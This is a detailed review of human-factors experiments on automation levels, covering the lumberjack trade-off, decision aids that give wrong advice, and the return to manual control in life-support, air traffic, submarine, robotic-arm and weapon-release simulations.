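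But this comparison doesn't show that a higher DOA makes recovery worse. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, the tau was 0.64 for routine performance and 0.03 for return-to-manual performance. Operators did better with a higher DOA while the machine worked, but without it they did about equally well whatever the DOA had been. Only four of the eight experiments showed the pattern that the lumberjack effect predicts, with a positive tau for routine performance and a negative one for return-to-manual performance.

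The effect on workload is less clear. Workload fell as DOA rose in six experiments but rose sharply in two. The published p-value appears to be wrong, because the t value of −1.284, from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the figure in the table. Performance on a second task gives some support for lower workload. The eight values in the table, five of which are zero, average 0.29, but the text of the article gives the average as +0.03, which is probably a misprint.

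The result for situation awareness is very close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The published t value of −1.809 gives a p of 0.0503 rather than 0.049. The difference between those two p values is unimportant, but a finding this close to the threshold needs support from other evidence. The measure is also mixed, because it combines questionnaires and direct tests with errors of omission and commission.

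Some of the loss may again come from the presence of automation. One of the 18 experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three aids with manual work. Participants followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often with each aid, while nearly everyone working by hand identified the fault correctly. The experiment has a tau of −0.71 for situation awareness, which is exactly the value the formula gives when awareness is higher in manual work and equal across the three aids. This probably means that having an aid made people less alert to the fault, but it is not evidence that a more automated aid had a larger effect.

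Wickens and his colleagues also looked for a link between lost situation awareness and poor recovery, and noted that two experiments with a strong trade-off between routine and return-to-manual performance also had clear losses of awareness. However, the experiment with the largest gap in the table, +1 for routine performance and −1 for return-to-manual performance, has a value of zero for situation awareness. The meta-analysis therefore offers little evidence that loss of awareness *causes* the poor recovery, though that explanation is plausible.

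### The boundary between diagnosing and choosing

The most influential claim for designers is that the trade-off becomes severe once a machine takes over some of the choosing, leaving operators much more vulnerable. Wickens and his colleagues inferred this from six experiments they picked out, in which some systems supported only information acquisition or analysis, while others also helped to select or carry out actions. The average tau for routine performance in these experiments was +0.68, compared with +0.51 overall. For return-to-manual performance it was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They suggested the generation effect as the reason for the increased vulnerability.

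The −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the table gives no value for return-to-manual performance for the other four. The two values are −0.816 and −1, which average −0.908. (The six routine values average 0.74 rather than 0.68, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Both experiments have the same three authors, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, and both used the same simulation, in which engineering students supervised the life-support system of a space capsule. A very strong correlation from two such similar experiments is much less convincing than the same figure from six separate ones.

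It is also doubtful that the drop occurred where claimed in either experiment. The value of −0.816 comes from the experiment by Manzey and colleagues. One of their aids diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the participant had approved them. When participants went back to manual work, the groups that had used the first two aids controlled the system better than they had at the start. Only the group whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse.

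The drop in performance came between recommending an action and carrying it out. If losing the choice of action were what harms operators, the drop should have come one step earlier, with the people who had received recommendations doing worse than those who had received only a diagnosis. To test the drop, Manzey and colleagues combined the diagnosis and recommendation groups and compared them with the third group. They described the result as "some, albeit weak, indications" of an effect. It appeared in one of their three performance measures, the time that oxygen spent outside its target range, but not in the share of correct diagnoses or the speed of diagnosis.

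Manual skill, which Wickens discussed in 2021, explains this pattern at least as well as the generation effect does. The first two groups kept practising how to stabilise the system, while the third left this to the machine. All three groups still practised diagnosis to some extent because they had to check the aid's answers, and their manual diagnosis did not suffer.

The other experiment compared two aids, one that diagnosed faults and one that also carried out the repairs after approval. It did not test an aid that stopped at recommending repairs, so it could not show whether a drop occurs between diagnosis and recommendation or later. Its participants worked once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Those with the more automated aid had more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, while those with the diagnostic aid did not. This finding, which depended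 on sleep loss, entered the meta-analysis as a perfect negative correlation.

These two experiments also account for much of the overall result. The other seven values for return-to-manual performance average −0.17, and the same one-tailed test on them gives a p of about 0.14. Seven small experiments could easily miss a real effect, so this doesn't show that the effect is absent. But the general claim about recovery and the claim about a boundary both depend heavily on these two experiments.

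Wrong advice might test the boundary better than a complete breakdown, because it shows whether operators question a machine that is still running. Two of the remaining four experiments included wrong advice, and Manzey and colleagues report that losses were larger in both when decision support was more automated. But the meta-analysis has no value from either experiment for return-to-manual performance or situation awareness, so its pooled figures include their results on the benefits of reliable automation but not on the harm from wrong advice. The boundary may still be real, but the evidence for it has to come mainly from individual experiments.

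### Whether medium automation is best

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris suggested that a medium level of automation might offer the best compromise, because it keeps operators involved. Wickens and his colleagues doubted that this was true in general. In their view, every increase in DOA adds some risk to return-to-manual performance, so a designer cannot find a degree below which routine performance improves without that risk. They recommended only that operators keep at least some part in choosing actions and carrying them out if poor recovery would be a serious problem.

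Kendall's tau is poorly suited to deciding between these views, because it measures a steady rise or fall. Suppose that operators recover best after using the middle of three aids and equally badly after the other two. The outcome ranks are 1.5, 3 and 1.5. Recovery improves from the first aid to the second and worsens from the second to the third, so C and D are both 1 and tau is zero. Tau would also be zero if all three aids did equally well. If every experiment had favoured medium automation in this way, the average would have shown no effect.

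Wickens and his colleagues acknowledged that ranks could not show whether the trade-off was linear. Ranks also cannot show that each increase in DOA adds risk. Return-to-manual performance could stay level through several increases and then fall at the last one, as it did in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and the correlation would still be strongly negative. Manzey and colleagues took that pattern as a point in favour of medium levels where operators need to maintain manual skills.

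In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. An operator who receives a diagnosis and a recommendation but still carries out the actions has what most people would call a medium DOA, and also the kind of involvement that the meta-analysis recommends. The disagreement is about whether that arrangement has a drawback of its own, and the pooled ranks do not settle this.

### Conditions that might change the trade-off

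Some of the 18 experiments found a strong trade-off and others none, so Wickens and his colleagues looked for differences between them that might explain this. One possibility was training, since people who have seen an aid fail during practice may check it more carefully, but none of the experiments used such training. Practice time varied, but mostly because some tasks were harder to learn than others, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the task.

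The number of tasks made no visible difference either. This is somewhat surprising if operators lose track of an automated task because they are distracted. Participants had only one task in four of the experiments, and these included some of the clearest losses of situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and Wickens and colleagues later called the lack of real operators in complex settings an "obvious drawback". Within the 18 experiments, the trade-off did not depend on whether participants were experts, but only three experiments had recruited experts.

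Displays matter most for the theory because Wickens hoped that transparency would help. The researchers found no sign in the 18 experiments that clearer displays reduced the harm from failures. They were reluctant to conclude that displays don't help, because they had too few experiments to detect a moderate benefit. That caution is reasonable and applies equally to training, experience and the number of tasks. There are only nine values for return-to-manual performance, so even the most balanced split leaves four in one group and five in the other.

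### Later meta-analyses

Pooling effect sizes from experiments that varied DOA would reduce several of these problems. Researchers could then tell a large loss from a small one, give more weight to larger experiments, and perhaps find where recovery begins to worsen. Two later meta-analyses address related questions.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, examined how drivers behave when a car automates part of the driving. Earlier findings were mixed, as they had been for Wickens and his colleagues. Some studies found that partial automation changed mental workload, while others found levels similar to manual driving. Partial driving automation covers only part of the DOA scale. Comparing it with manual driving can show what happens when a driver switches such a system on, but not whether a more automated car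 would leave the same driver less able to take over.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This supports one part of the lumberjack argument, that people who understand the situation better tend to perform better, but it doesn't show whether a higher DOA reduces their understanding. The association could also arise because skilled operators are good at both, in which case restoring awareness with a better display would improve performance less than the correlation suggests.

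One of the original 18 experiments, still unpublished when the meta-analysis appeared, had the strongest pattern in the table, with a tau of +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness. It appears to be the study that Li, Wickens and colleagues later published on operators controlling a simulated robotic arm in routine conditions and when something went wrong. The meta-analysis has no return-to-manual value for this experiment, so it is not part of the average for recovery after a breakdown.

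## Experiments comparing information support with recommended decisions

In some experiments, researchers give one group information about a situation and another group a recommendation about what to do, and make each aid wrong some of the time. Wickens and his colleagues believed that operators become more vulnerable once a machine takes over some of the choosing, which implies that wrong recommendations should do more harm than wrong information. Wrong recommendations did do more harm in experiments on aircraft identification, in-flight icing and military targeting, but not in a simulated life-support system, where researchers also recorded what participants checked.

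### Wrong information and wrong recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990) ran one of the earliest comparisons, using a simulated air defence task in which participants identified aircraft. Some participants saw information about each aircraft's status, and others saw a recommended identification. Inaccurate help harmed performance more among those who saw only recommendations. A likely reason is that people with status information still had to work out the answer themselves, which gave them another chance to notice inconsistencies. But a recommended identification is close to a diagnosis, so the experiment is only a loose test of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action.

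Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two aids for pilots dealing with icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can both make a pilot lose control, but they call for nearly opposite corrections. The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that identified the type of icing, and the third had a command display that also recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches to landing. The displays were accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others, and the researchers also varied how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

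Accurate aids of either kind improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Pilots with inaccurate aids did worse than those with none, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. According to Manzey and colleagues, the main problem was that pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Pilots most need an aid in unfamiliar icing, where they are also least able to tell that it is wrong.

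Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Hardly any aid is, so taken literally, that advice would rule out nearly every recommendation in such work. The advice makes sense if both displays help equally when they are right, because the status display does less harm when it is wrong. If a command display helps more in routine use, a designer has to weigh that gain against the greater harm when it is wrong, as with any other increase in DOA.

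Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) described a research programme for a smart icing system that would do more than either display. It would estimate how ice had changed an aircraft's performance and control, then run the ice protection automatically, keep the aircraft within safe limits and, in severe icing, adapt the flight controls. Pilots at the time received no processed information of this kind, so the status display also gave them something new. But the comparison was between two ways of advising the crew, and pilots might respond differently to a system that also took over part of the flying.

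Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task, in which 18 participants decided how to engage enemy targets. One aid gave them information, and three others supported the decision at different levels, up to recommending a single choice. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every aid improved performance when it was right, but wrong help made decisions less accurate than unaided ones. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific choice.

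The aids were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. At 80 per cent, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, whereas at 60 per cent both kinds of help did harm. Perhaps participants accepted recommendations less readily when two in five were wrong. If so, the extra danger of recommendations could grow as aids become more reliable, although two levels of reliability are too few to establish that.

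Rovira and three colleagues varied the demands of a task in a 2014 study. Under high demand, reliable automation improved accuracy, and imperfect automation did not reduce it below the level people reached without automation. Under low demand, accuracy hardly varied.

### What a recommendation adds

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) argue that decision aids depend more on calibrated trust (trust that matches the aid's real reliability) than information aids do. They cite research in which people performed better with information automation than without it, even when it was only 70 per cent reliable. A user given a recommendation typically has to comply or refuse, so misplaced trust leads directly to a wrong decision.

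Their own experiment simply illustrates what a recommendation contains. Participants searched buildings that might hide gunmen, after a robot had surveyed each building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but a participant in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. If the chance of gunmen is *p*, the average search in light armour takes 3 + 20*p* seconds. This equals 7 seconds when *p* is 0.2, so a robot that minimised average time would recommend heavy armour whenever *p* exceeded 0.2.

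Someone who sees only the estimated danger can apply a different threshold from the robot's. A soldier in a real building would presumably choose heavy armour at a much lower risk, because an injury is far worse than losing 20 seconds. If he follows the robot's recommendation instead, he adopts its threshold, probably without knowing what it is.

Each of the three robots the participants worked with recommended what armour to wear. Beyond that, one reported only whether gunmen were present, while another also displayed a bar indicating how much danger it had sensed. This design can reveal whether supporting information helps people judge a recommendation, but it can't separate the effects of information and recommendation, because nobody received the information alone. People also need time and attention to process added information, so Akash and colleagues developed a method for changing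 the amount during the task, based on estimates of the user's trust and workload.

### When the diagnosis leaves little to choose

The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of aids at successive stages. An alarm came on when a part of the simulated space capsule, such as a valve, broke. The participant had to identify which of nine possible faults had caused it and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair took a minute, during which the participant or the aid had to keep the affected system stable.

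Fifty-six engineering students learned the system in one session and returned another day for the experiment. They worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. A quarter never had an aid. The rest worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and in between each used one of the three aids in the table below. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses.

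Students with any of the aids ordered the right repair at the first attempt almost every time, while students without one did so about 91 per cent of the time. The table gives the other main results for the three groups, each with 14 students. The two times are averages for periods when the aid was working properly.

| Work done by the aid | Time to order the correct repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
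|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 |
| Diagnosis, recommended actions and their execution | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 |

The third aid kept the oxygen steadier, as expected, because it was the only one that controlled the oxygen. More surprisingly, students accepted the diagnosis and ordered a repair more than 7 seconds sooner when the aid would also do the rest of the work, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Automating the last stage thus changed how people handled an earlier stage that was the same in every group.

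The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 students with an aid, whereas 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly. The similar numbers for the three aids are weak evidence that they were equally harmful, because groups of 14 are too small to reliably detect any but very large differences. If 36 per cent of people would follow wrong advice from one aid, the figure for another would have to be about 82 per cent for an experiment of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

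The task may also explain why the aids did equally badly in the life-support experiment. Once a student accepted a diagnosis, the repair followed from it, so even the diagnostic aid left little to choose. In the targeting task, a participant who understands the situation still has to choose between several ways of engaging the enemy. Recommendations may therefore be most dangerous when understanding the situation is not enough to decide what to do. To test this, researchers would need an aid that sometimes gave a wrong recommendation with a correct diagnosis, because in the life-support experiment the advice was wrong only because the diagnosis was.

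In the same laboratory's earlier experiment on sleep loss, each of the 32 students received 36 correct diagnoses over a day session and a night session before the first wrong one. Again, whether the aid also carried out repairs made no detectable difference to how many students it misled, but the time of day did. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

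At night the students spent longer on each diagnosis (22.7 seconds compared with 19.6) and looked at more of the readings needed to verify it, although tired people might be expected to check less. They seem to have compensated for being tired, but this took more effort and slowed their responses on a second task. How cautious people felt apparently mattered more in this simulation than which stages the machine performed.

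### What participants checked

The simulation hid each reading until the participant clicked on it and then displayed it for 10 seconds. Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis, then compared that list with the log of clicks.

By that standard the students were fairly diligent. On average they looked at 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and the figure hardly changed over the three blocks with an aid. Over time they gave up looking at readings that were useful but not essential, which seems sensible. They checked faults less completely when verifying them took more work. They completed 97.6 per cent of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened.

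The aids led to different results only for the most complex faults. For those faults, students whose aid carried out repairs completed fewer of the steps than the other two groups. Most of them looked at the readings but tended to skip the adjustments. Theirs was also the only aid that spared students from making adjustments during a repair, so they may have carried the habit of not making them into another part of the job.

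Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they noticed a conflict and stopped to think about it, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

A second experiment tested the idea with 88 students, all of whom used the aid that carried out repairs. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to report what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without having checked everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the wrong diagnosis implied,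 when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble remembering the readings. This difference is consistent with inattention, but memory could partly explain it. People who notice a contradiction have good reason to remember it, and people who accept a diagnosis may later fill in a forgotten reading with what the diagnosis implies. Four such cases in the questionnaire are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

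In the experiment with day and night sessions, incomplete checking was the more obvious problem. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis in the day sessions, the students it misled had looked at an average of 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings, while those who caught the error had looked at all of them. Making the raw data easier to open might have helped the misled students, but it would have done little for anyone who opened the right reading and failed to take it in.

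### Missed events and wrong advice

Following a wrong diagnosis is an error of commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described an example in which student volunteers made errors about 65 per cent of the time when a computer gave them deliberately wrong prompts, even though the flight instruments in front of them contradicted the prompts. The description resembles an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), whose participants also made errors of omission. They missed events that their aid had not flagged, and people who monitored the same task without an aid did better.

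Either error can start at any of the first three stages. At the information acquisition stage, a hospital monitor may fail to highlight a falling blood pressure, so the nurse misses it, or it may highlight a faulty reading and lead her to treat a healthy patient. An analysis aid may raise no alert for an infection, or may name the wrong one. A list of recommended treatments may leave out a drug the patient needs, and a physician could overlook the omission even if everything on the list is correct. The list may also include a drug the patient is allergic to.

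The two errors call for different kinds of checking. The physician has to examine a single recommendation when it appears to catch wrong advice, but she has to keep monitoring everything, without a prompt, to catch an event the aid missed. If the aid removes readings from the screen, as some filters do, she may not be able to see the ones that would reveal the event.

The life-support experiments could measure only one of these problems, because the alarm came on for every fault and participants never had to find a fault that the system had missed. An aid that selects information often fails by leaving something out, so experiments that include only wrong advice may make information support look safer than it is.

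### One surprise or many errors

An aid's first failure can surprise each participant only once, so Manzey and colleagues needed 42 students with aids to collect 42 responses to a first wrong diagnosis. Researchers who let an aid fail repeatedly collect far more data from each participant, so experiments with a few dozen people can compare several aids. But their participants soon learn that the aid makes mistakes.

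The second life-support experiment gives an estimate of how much difference that knowledge makes. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the very beginning. When it was wrong at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The first group's trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They checked nearly all the necessary readings throughout (97.4 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent for students who had not seen a failure).

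Experiments with frequent failures therefore probably underestimate how readily people follow the first wrong recommendation from an aid they have learned to trust. Instructors can apply this finding by letting trainees see an aid fail before they depend on it. How long the lesson lasts is unknown, because the students met their second wrong diagnosis within hours of the first, while an operator may work for years between failures.

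More experience with a reliable aid did not clearly make people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that longer experience makes the error less likely. They also differ a good deal from the first experiment, in which 5 of 14 followed the wrong diagnosis from the same type of aid after 18 correct ones. Two earlier studies with the same kind of task found rates of 21 and 75 per cent. Because results vary this much between similar experiments, a difference of one or two students between aids within one experiment is very weak evidence that the aids differ.

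Nearly all the participants in the life-support experiments were in their twenties, and none had done the task before the training. This is reasonable for studying how attention to an aid changes over a few hours, but less suited to studying the slow loss of manual skill. Manzey and colleagues found only weak effects on the return to manual work and suspected that these underestimated the loss in real jobs. Experienced operators could also do better than students because they know what a normal reading looks like. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots, though only nine in each group, and found that wrong commands still misled them.

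### Levels of choosing

Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared levels of automation in a navigation task by varying how much of the decision an expert system left to people. After the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions without it, and those with poorer situation awareness had more trouble. Endsley and Kiris attributed these problems to people passively receiving an answer instead of actively working one out. People lost less situation awareness when the system left more of the decision to them.

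With such results, an intermediate level can look attractive even if it is best for neither routine performance nor recovery. Suppose that low, medium and high automation score 70, 85 and 90 in routine use, and 80, 75 and 50 after a failure. The medium level has the highest average, at 80 compared with 75 for low and 70 for high. A designer who gave much less weight to failures would choose high automation from the same figures. Endsley and Kiris's recommendation of medium levels can therefore be right for some systems even if each increase in automation improves routine performance and worsens recovery.

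Medium levels also differ from one another. According to Manzey and colleagues, the group that lost most when it returned to manual decisions had used an expert system that acted only after the person agreed, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Its members had kept authority over every decision but apparently got little practice in making decisions themselves.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* went further by separating the jobs of monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty participants shared these jobs with a computer in various ways while controlling a changing simulated system, and the automation failed several times. Performance benefited most when the computer implemented the choice, but only in normal operation. After a failure, people recovered worse if they had not been implementing actions.

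Automating the selection of options improved performance only slightly, but it lowered participants' workload and raised their situation awareness. The generation effect would suggest lower situation awareness. Perhaps participants used the attention this freed to watch the system, since that was their main task. A nurse with other patients to see might use it for them instead. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, possibly because people spent time comparing the computer's ideas with their own.

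These results favour particular divisions of work more than an intermediate level of automation in general. A system counts as intermediate whether the computer selects the action and the person carries it out, or the person selects it and the computer carries it out. The evidence on recovery, including that from the life-support experiment, favours having the person carry out the action. This prepares operators for when the automation fails, but it would not have helped the pilots who received the wrong command for the ice on their aircraft.

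## Experiments with automation that acts

When a machine recommends a treatment, the physician has at least one chance to question it before giving it. If the machine instead delivers the drug without waiting for approval, she can catch a mistake only by checking its work when nothing requires her to. Researchers have used simulations of air traffic control, submarine tracking, robotic arm control and military flight to compare machines that act with machines that stop at an earlier stage.

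### Highlighting conflicts and resolving them

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. The students accepted aircraft entering a sector of airspace, handed over those leaving it, and looked for conflicts. Two aircraft were in conflict if they would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft held their speed and altitude, so a student could predict a conflict by finding two at the same altitude on converging paths and judging whether they would reach the crossing point at about the same time. Clicking on both aircraft sent one 1,000 feet higher.

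Half of the students had an aid that highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. The highlighted pairs included 18 near misses, which came close but stayed far enough apart, so the student still had to judge each pair and act. The other 102 students had an aid that resolved conflicts itself. As soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a conflicting pair, the aid sent one of them to a higher altitude and recorded this in a log. Both aids handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

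The automation failed without warning. The highlighting aid did not mark the conflicting aircraft, the acting aid took no action, and the screen still showed the automation as active. Griffiths and colleagues call the student's response return-to-manual performance, but it combines noticing the failure with dealing with it, and the automation kept handling other conflicts.

Students with the acting aid took 12.1 seconds longer than those with the highlighting aid to resolve the conflicts the aid missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations. If times in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen student with the acting aid would be slower than one with the highlighting aid about 63 per cent of the time.

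The share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.14). Response times cover only the conflicts that students resolved, so a conflict that a student never noticed does not lengthen the average.

Over the three half-hour scenarios, a student with the highlighting aid had a conflict to resolve about every three minutes, while a student with the acting aid had one about every 15 minutes. The delay could come from losing track of the traffic, but also from having less practice at intervening or less reason to expect to need to. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not separate these explanations. They also had no group that faced the same six conflicts without an aid, so the 12.1-second difference compares only two kinds of automation. Either aid might have made students slower or faster than they would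 have been by hand.

In routine use, students with the highlighting aid raised more false alarms (a difference of 0.63 standard deviations) by trying to separate pairs that would have passed safely. Students also trusted the acting aid much more (0.95 standard deviations), although both aids handled 80 per cent of conflicts. Perhaps the highlighted near misses made the highlighting aid look less accurate than it was.

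The lumberjack argument depends on automation lowering workload, but workload was only slightly lower with the acting aid, and not significantly so (p = 0.08). Engagement was also a little lower, at the edge of significance, and fatigue was about the same. The delay was clearer than the drop in workload that is supposed to cause it.

### When students missed a conflict

The simulation paused every three minutes while students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the aid and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues averaged the last two ratings before each failure and compared the result with the student's average over all 30 pauses. For example, if a student's workload ratings averaged 5 and she gave ratings of 6 and 8 before a failure, she was two points above her average.

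The table gives the change in a student's odds of resolving a missed conflict when a rating was one point above her own average.

| Rating one point above own average | Both groups together | Highlighting aid | Acting aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | divided by 1.75 | divided by 2.02 | divided by 1.51 |
| Fatigue | divided by 1.40 | divided by 1.71 | no reliable change |
| Trust | multiplied by 1.36 | multiplied by 1.54 | no reliable change |

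Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A student who usually resolved 80 per cent of missed conflicts would have odds of 4 to 1. One extra point of workload would lower that student's rate from 80 per cent to about 70. One extra point of fatigue would instead lower it to 74, and one extra point of trust would raise it to 84. Students whose average fatigue was higher than that of the others also resolved fewer conflicts.

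In the last two columns, fatigue seems to matter less with the acting aid, but the difference may be chance. When Griffiths and colleagues let the effects of the ratings differ between the two aids, their model fitted the data no better.

Some of the other effects may also be due to chance. Across the two groups, the researchers estimated 24 effects of the ratings on speed and accuracy, and four were significant. About one would be expected to reach significance even if none of the ratings mattered, so the four are probably not all due to chance, though any one of them could be.

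*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), an earlier study by the same researchers, tested 102 students with the same acting aid. Its results differ from those of the 2025 study, which is another reason for caution. In 2022, rises in trust slowed the responses of students whose trust was average or higher, by 9.79 seconds per point among those with high trust. Rises in fatigue made the least tired students faster, by 5.24 seconds per point, and workload had no effect. With the acting aid in 2025, workload had an effect but trust and fatigue did not.

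The students in the later study had spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft before the main task and reported more fatigue and workload. That may explain part of the discrepancy, although they resolved missed conflicts about as quickly and as often as the earlier students.

The reversal for trust is understandable because a rating from 1 to 10 cannot distinguish between two kinds of trust. Someone may trust an aid more because she has stopped thinking about it, or because she has learned when it works and when it doesn't. Failures should be harder to catch with the first kind of trust and easier with the second.

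Even with the acting aid, students did worse when they felt busier than usual. This fits poorly with the idea that operators of highly automated systems miss failures because they have too little to do, but both could be true. An operator may lose track of the traffic in a quiet half hour and also miss a conflict when she has to handle several aircraft at once.

The pauses may have made failures easier to catch. The aircraft stayed on the screen and students could take as long as they liked to answer, so they had time to look for conflicts. Controllers at work have no such pauses, so the delay with an aid that acts could be longer for them.

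### Machines that stop asking for approval

The Loft group at the University of Western Australia, which also ran the air traffic studies, used a submarine tracking task to compare automation that recommends an action with automation that carries it out. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2022), participants monitored contacts, the vessels that a submarine's sensors detect. The task was to classify each contact, mark where it would come closest and dive when necessary. One group had no automation, another received recommended classifications, and a third had automation that classified the contacts itself. Late in the task, the automation got a classification wrong.

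Both kinds of automation reduced workload. Recommendations improved classification but made people worse at the tasks they still did by hand, presumably because reading and accepting advice takes time. The automation that acted did not make people worse at those tasks. Its users also had no worse situation awareness than people without automation, and they performed no worse when they returned to manual control.

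The acting automation looks better on those measures, but its users were less likely than people who received recommendations to notice the wrong classification. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked without automation.

This result fits poorly with the usual explanation of the lumberjack effect, that operators recover badly because they have lost situation awareness. Here, operators noticed fewer failures with no measurable loss of situation awareness. Knowing the general situation may not help an operator who never looks at the one contact the machine has misclassified.

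Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a harsher trade-off in *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*. Thirty-six participants moved a simulated robotic arm to a series of positions. One kind of automation recommended camera views and another helped control the arm's path, and the researchers varied the stage each supported. As the automation supported later stages, performance steadily improved and workload fell. But when the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed, operators with later-stage automation did much worse.

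They recommended a medium stage, because a failure that an operator overlooks or cannot correct in time could be catastrophic. That trade-off is sensible in orbit, where an arm could damage a spacecraft, but would make less sense for an arm that sorts parcels.

These results seem to conflict with those from the life-support simulation, where an aid that carried out repairs misled no more students than one that only diagnosed the fault. This may be because the life-support aid waited for approval (level 5 on the ten-level scale), whereas the air traffic aid resolved conflicts first and reported afterwards (level 7). Approval gave the life-support students a chance to check the aid before it acted, which the air traffic students did not have. However, the tasks differed in many other ways, so this comparison can only suggest the explanation.

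### Keeping the weapon release

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) came closer to varying approval alone. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they followed a path, responded to changes in lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target, selected a weapon and fired it. In another, the computer did everything up to firing, and the pilot checked the target and the choice of weapon before firing it. The pilots did the flying and monitoring by hand throughout.

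Pilots followed the path most accurately when the computer fired the weapon, less accurately when they released it themselves, and least accurately when they did all the targeting. But they responded faster to a changed light or gauge when they kept the weapon release, taking 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation. Hancock concluded that the performance results supported leaving the release to the pilot.

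That is weak support for the advice, because full automation was better for flying the path. The monitoring result may also have another cause. Before the fully automated trial, Hancock told the pilots that he would ask how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, so they had to keep a count, which may have slowed their responses to the gauges.

The computer selected the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. Pilots under full automation failed to account correctly for such an error only once. People who expect to be asked about a machine's mistakes evidently notice most of them, at least over six minutes. But noticing an error was of little use under full automation, because the computer fired without any input from the pilot. A pilot who kept control of the weapon release could refuse to fire. This is a better reason for leaving the release to the pilot than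 the half-second advantage on the gauges, and it applies to any harmful, irreversible action.

Hancock expected full automation to raise workload, because pilots would feel responsible for an action they did not control, but their workload ratings did not differ between the conditions. He suggested that a difference between manual and automated work might have been hidden because the manual trials lasted four minutes instead of six. The two automated conditions were equally long, so trial length cannot explain why their ratings did not differ, but the sample of only 12 might explain it.

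### Seeing failures in training, and checking by choice

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training reduces misuse. The 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process. All of them learned that it could fail, but only half experienced failures during training. Those participants checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk of misuse but might not remove it.

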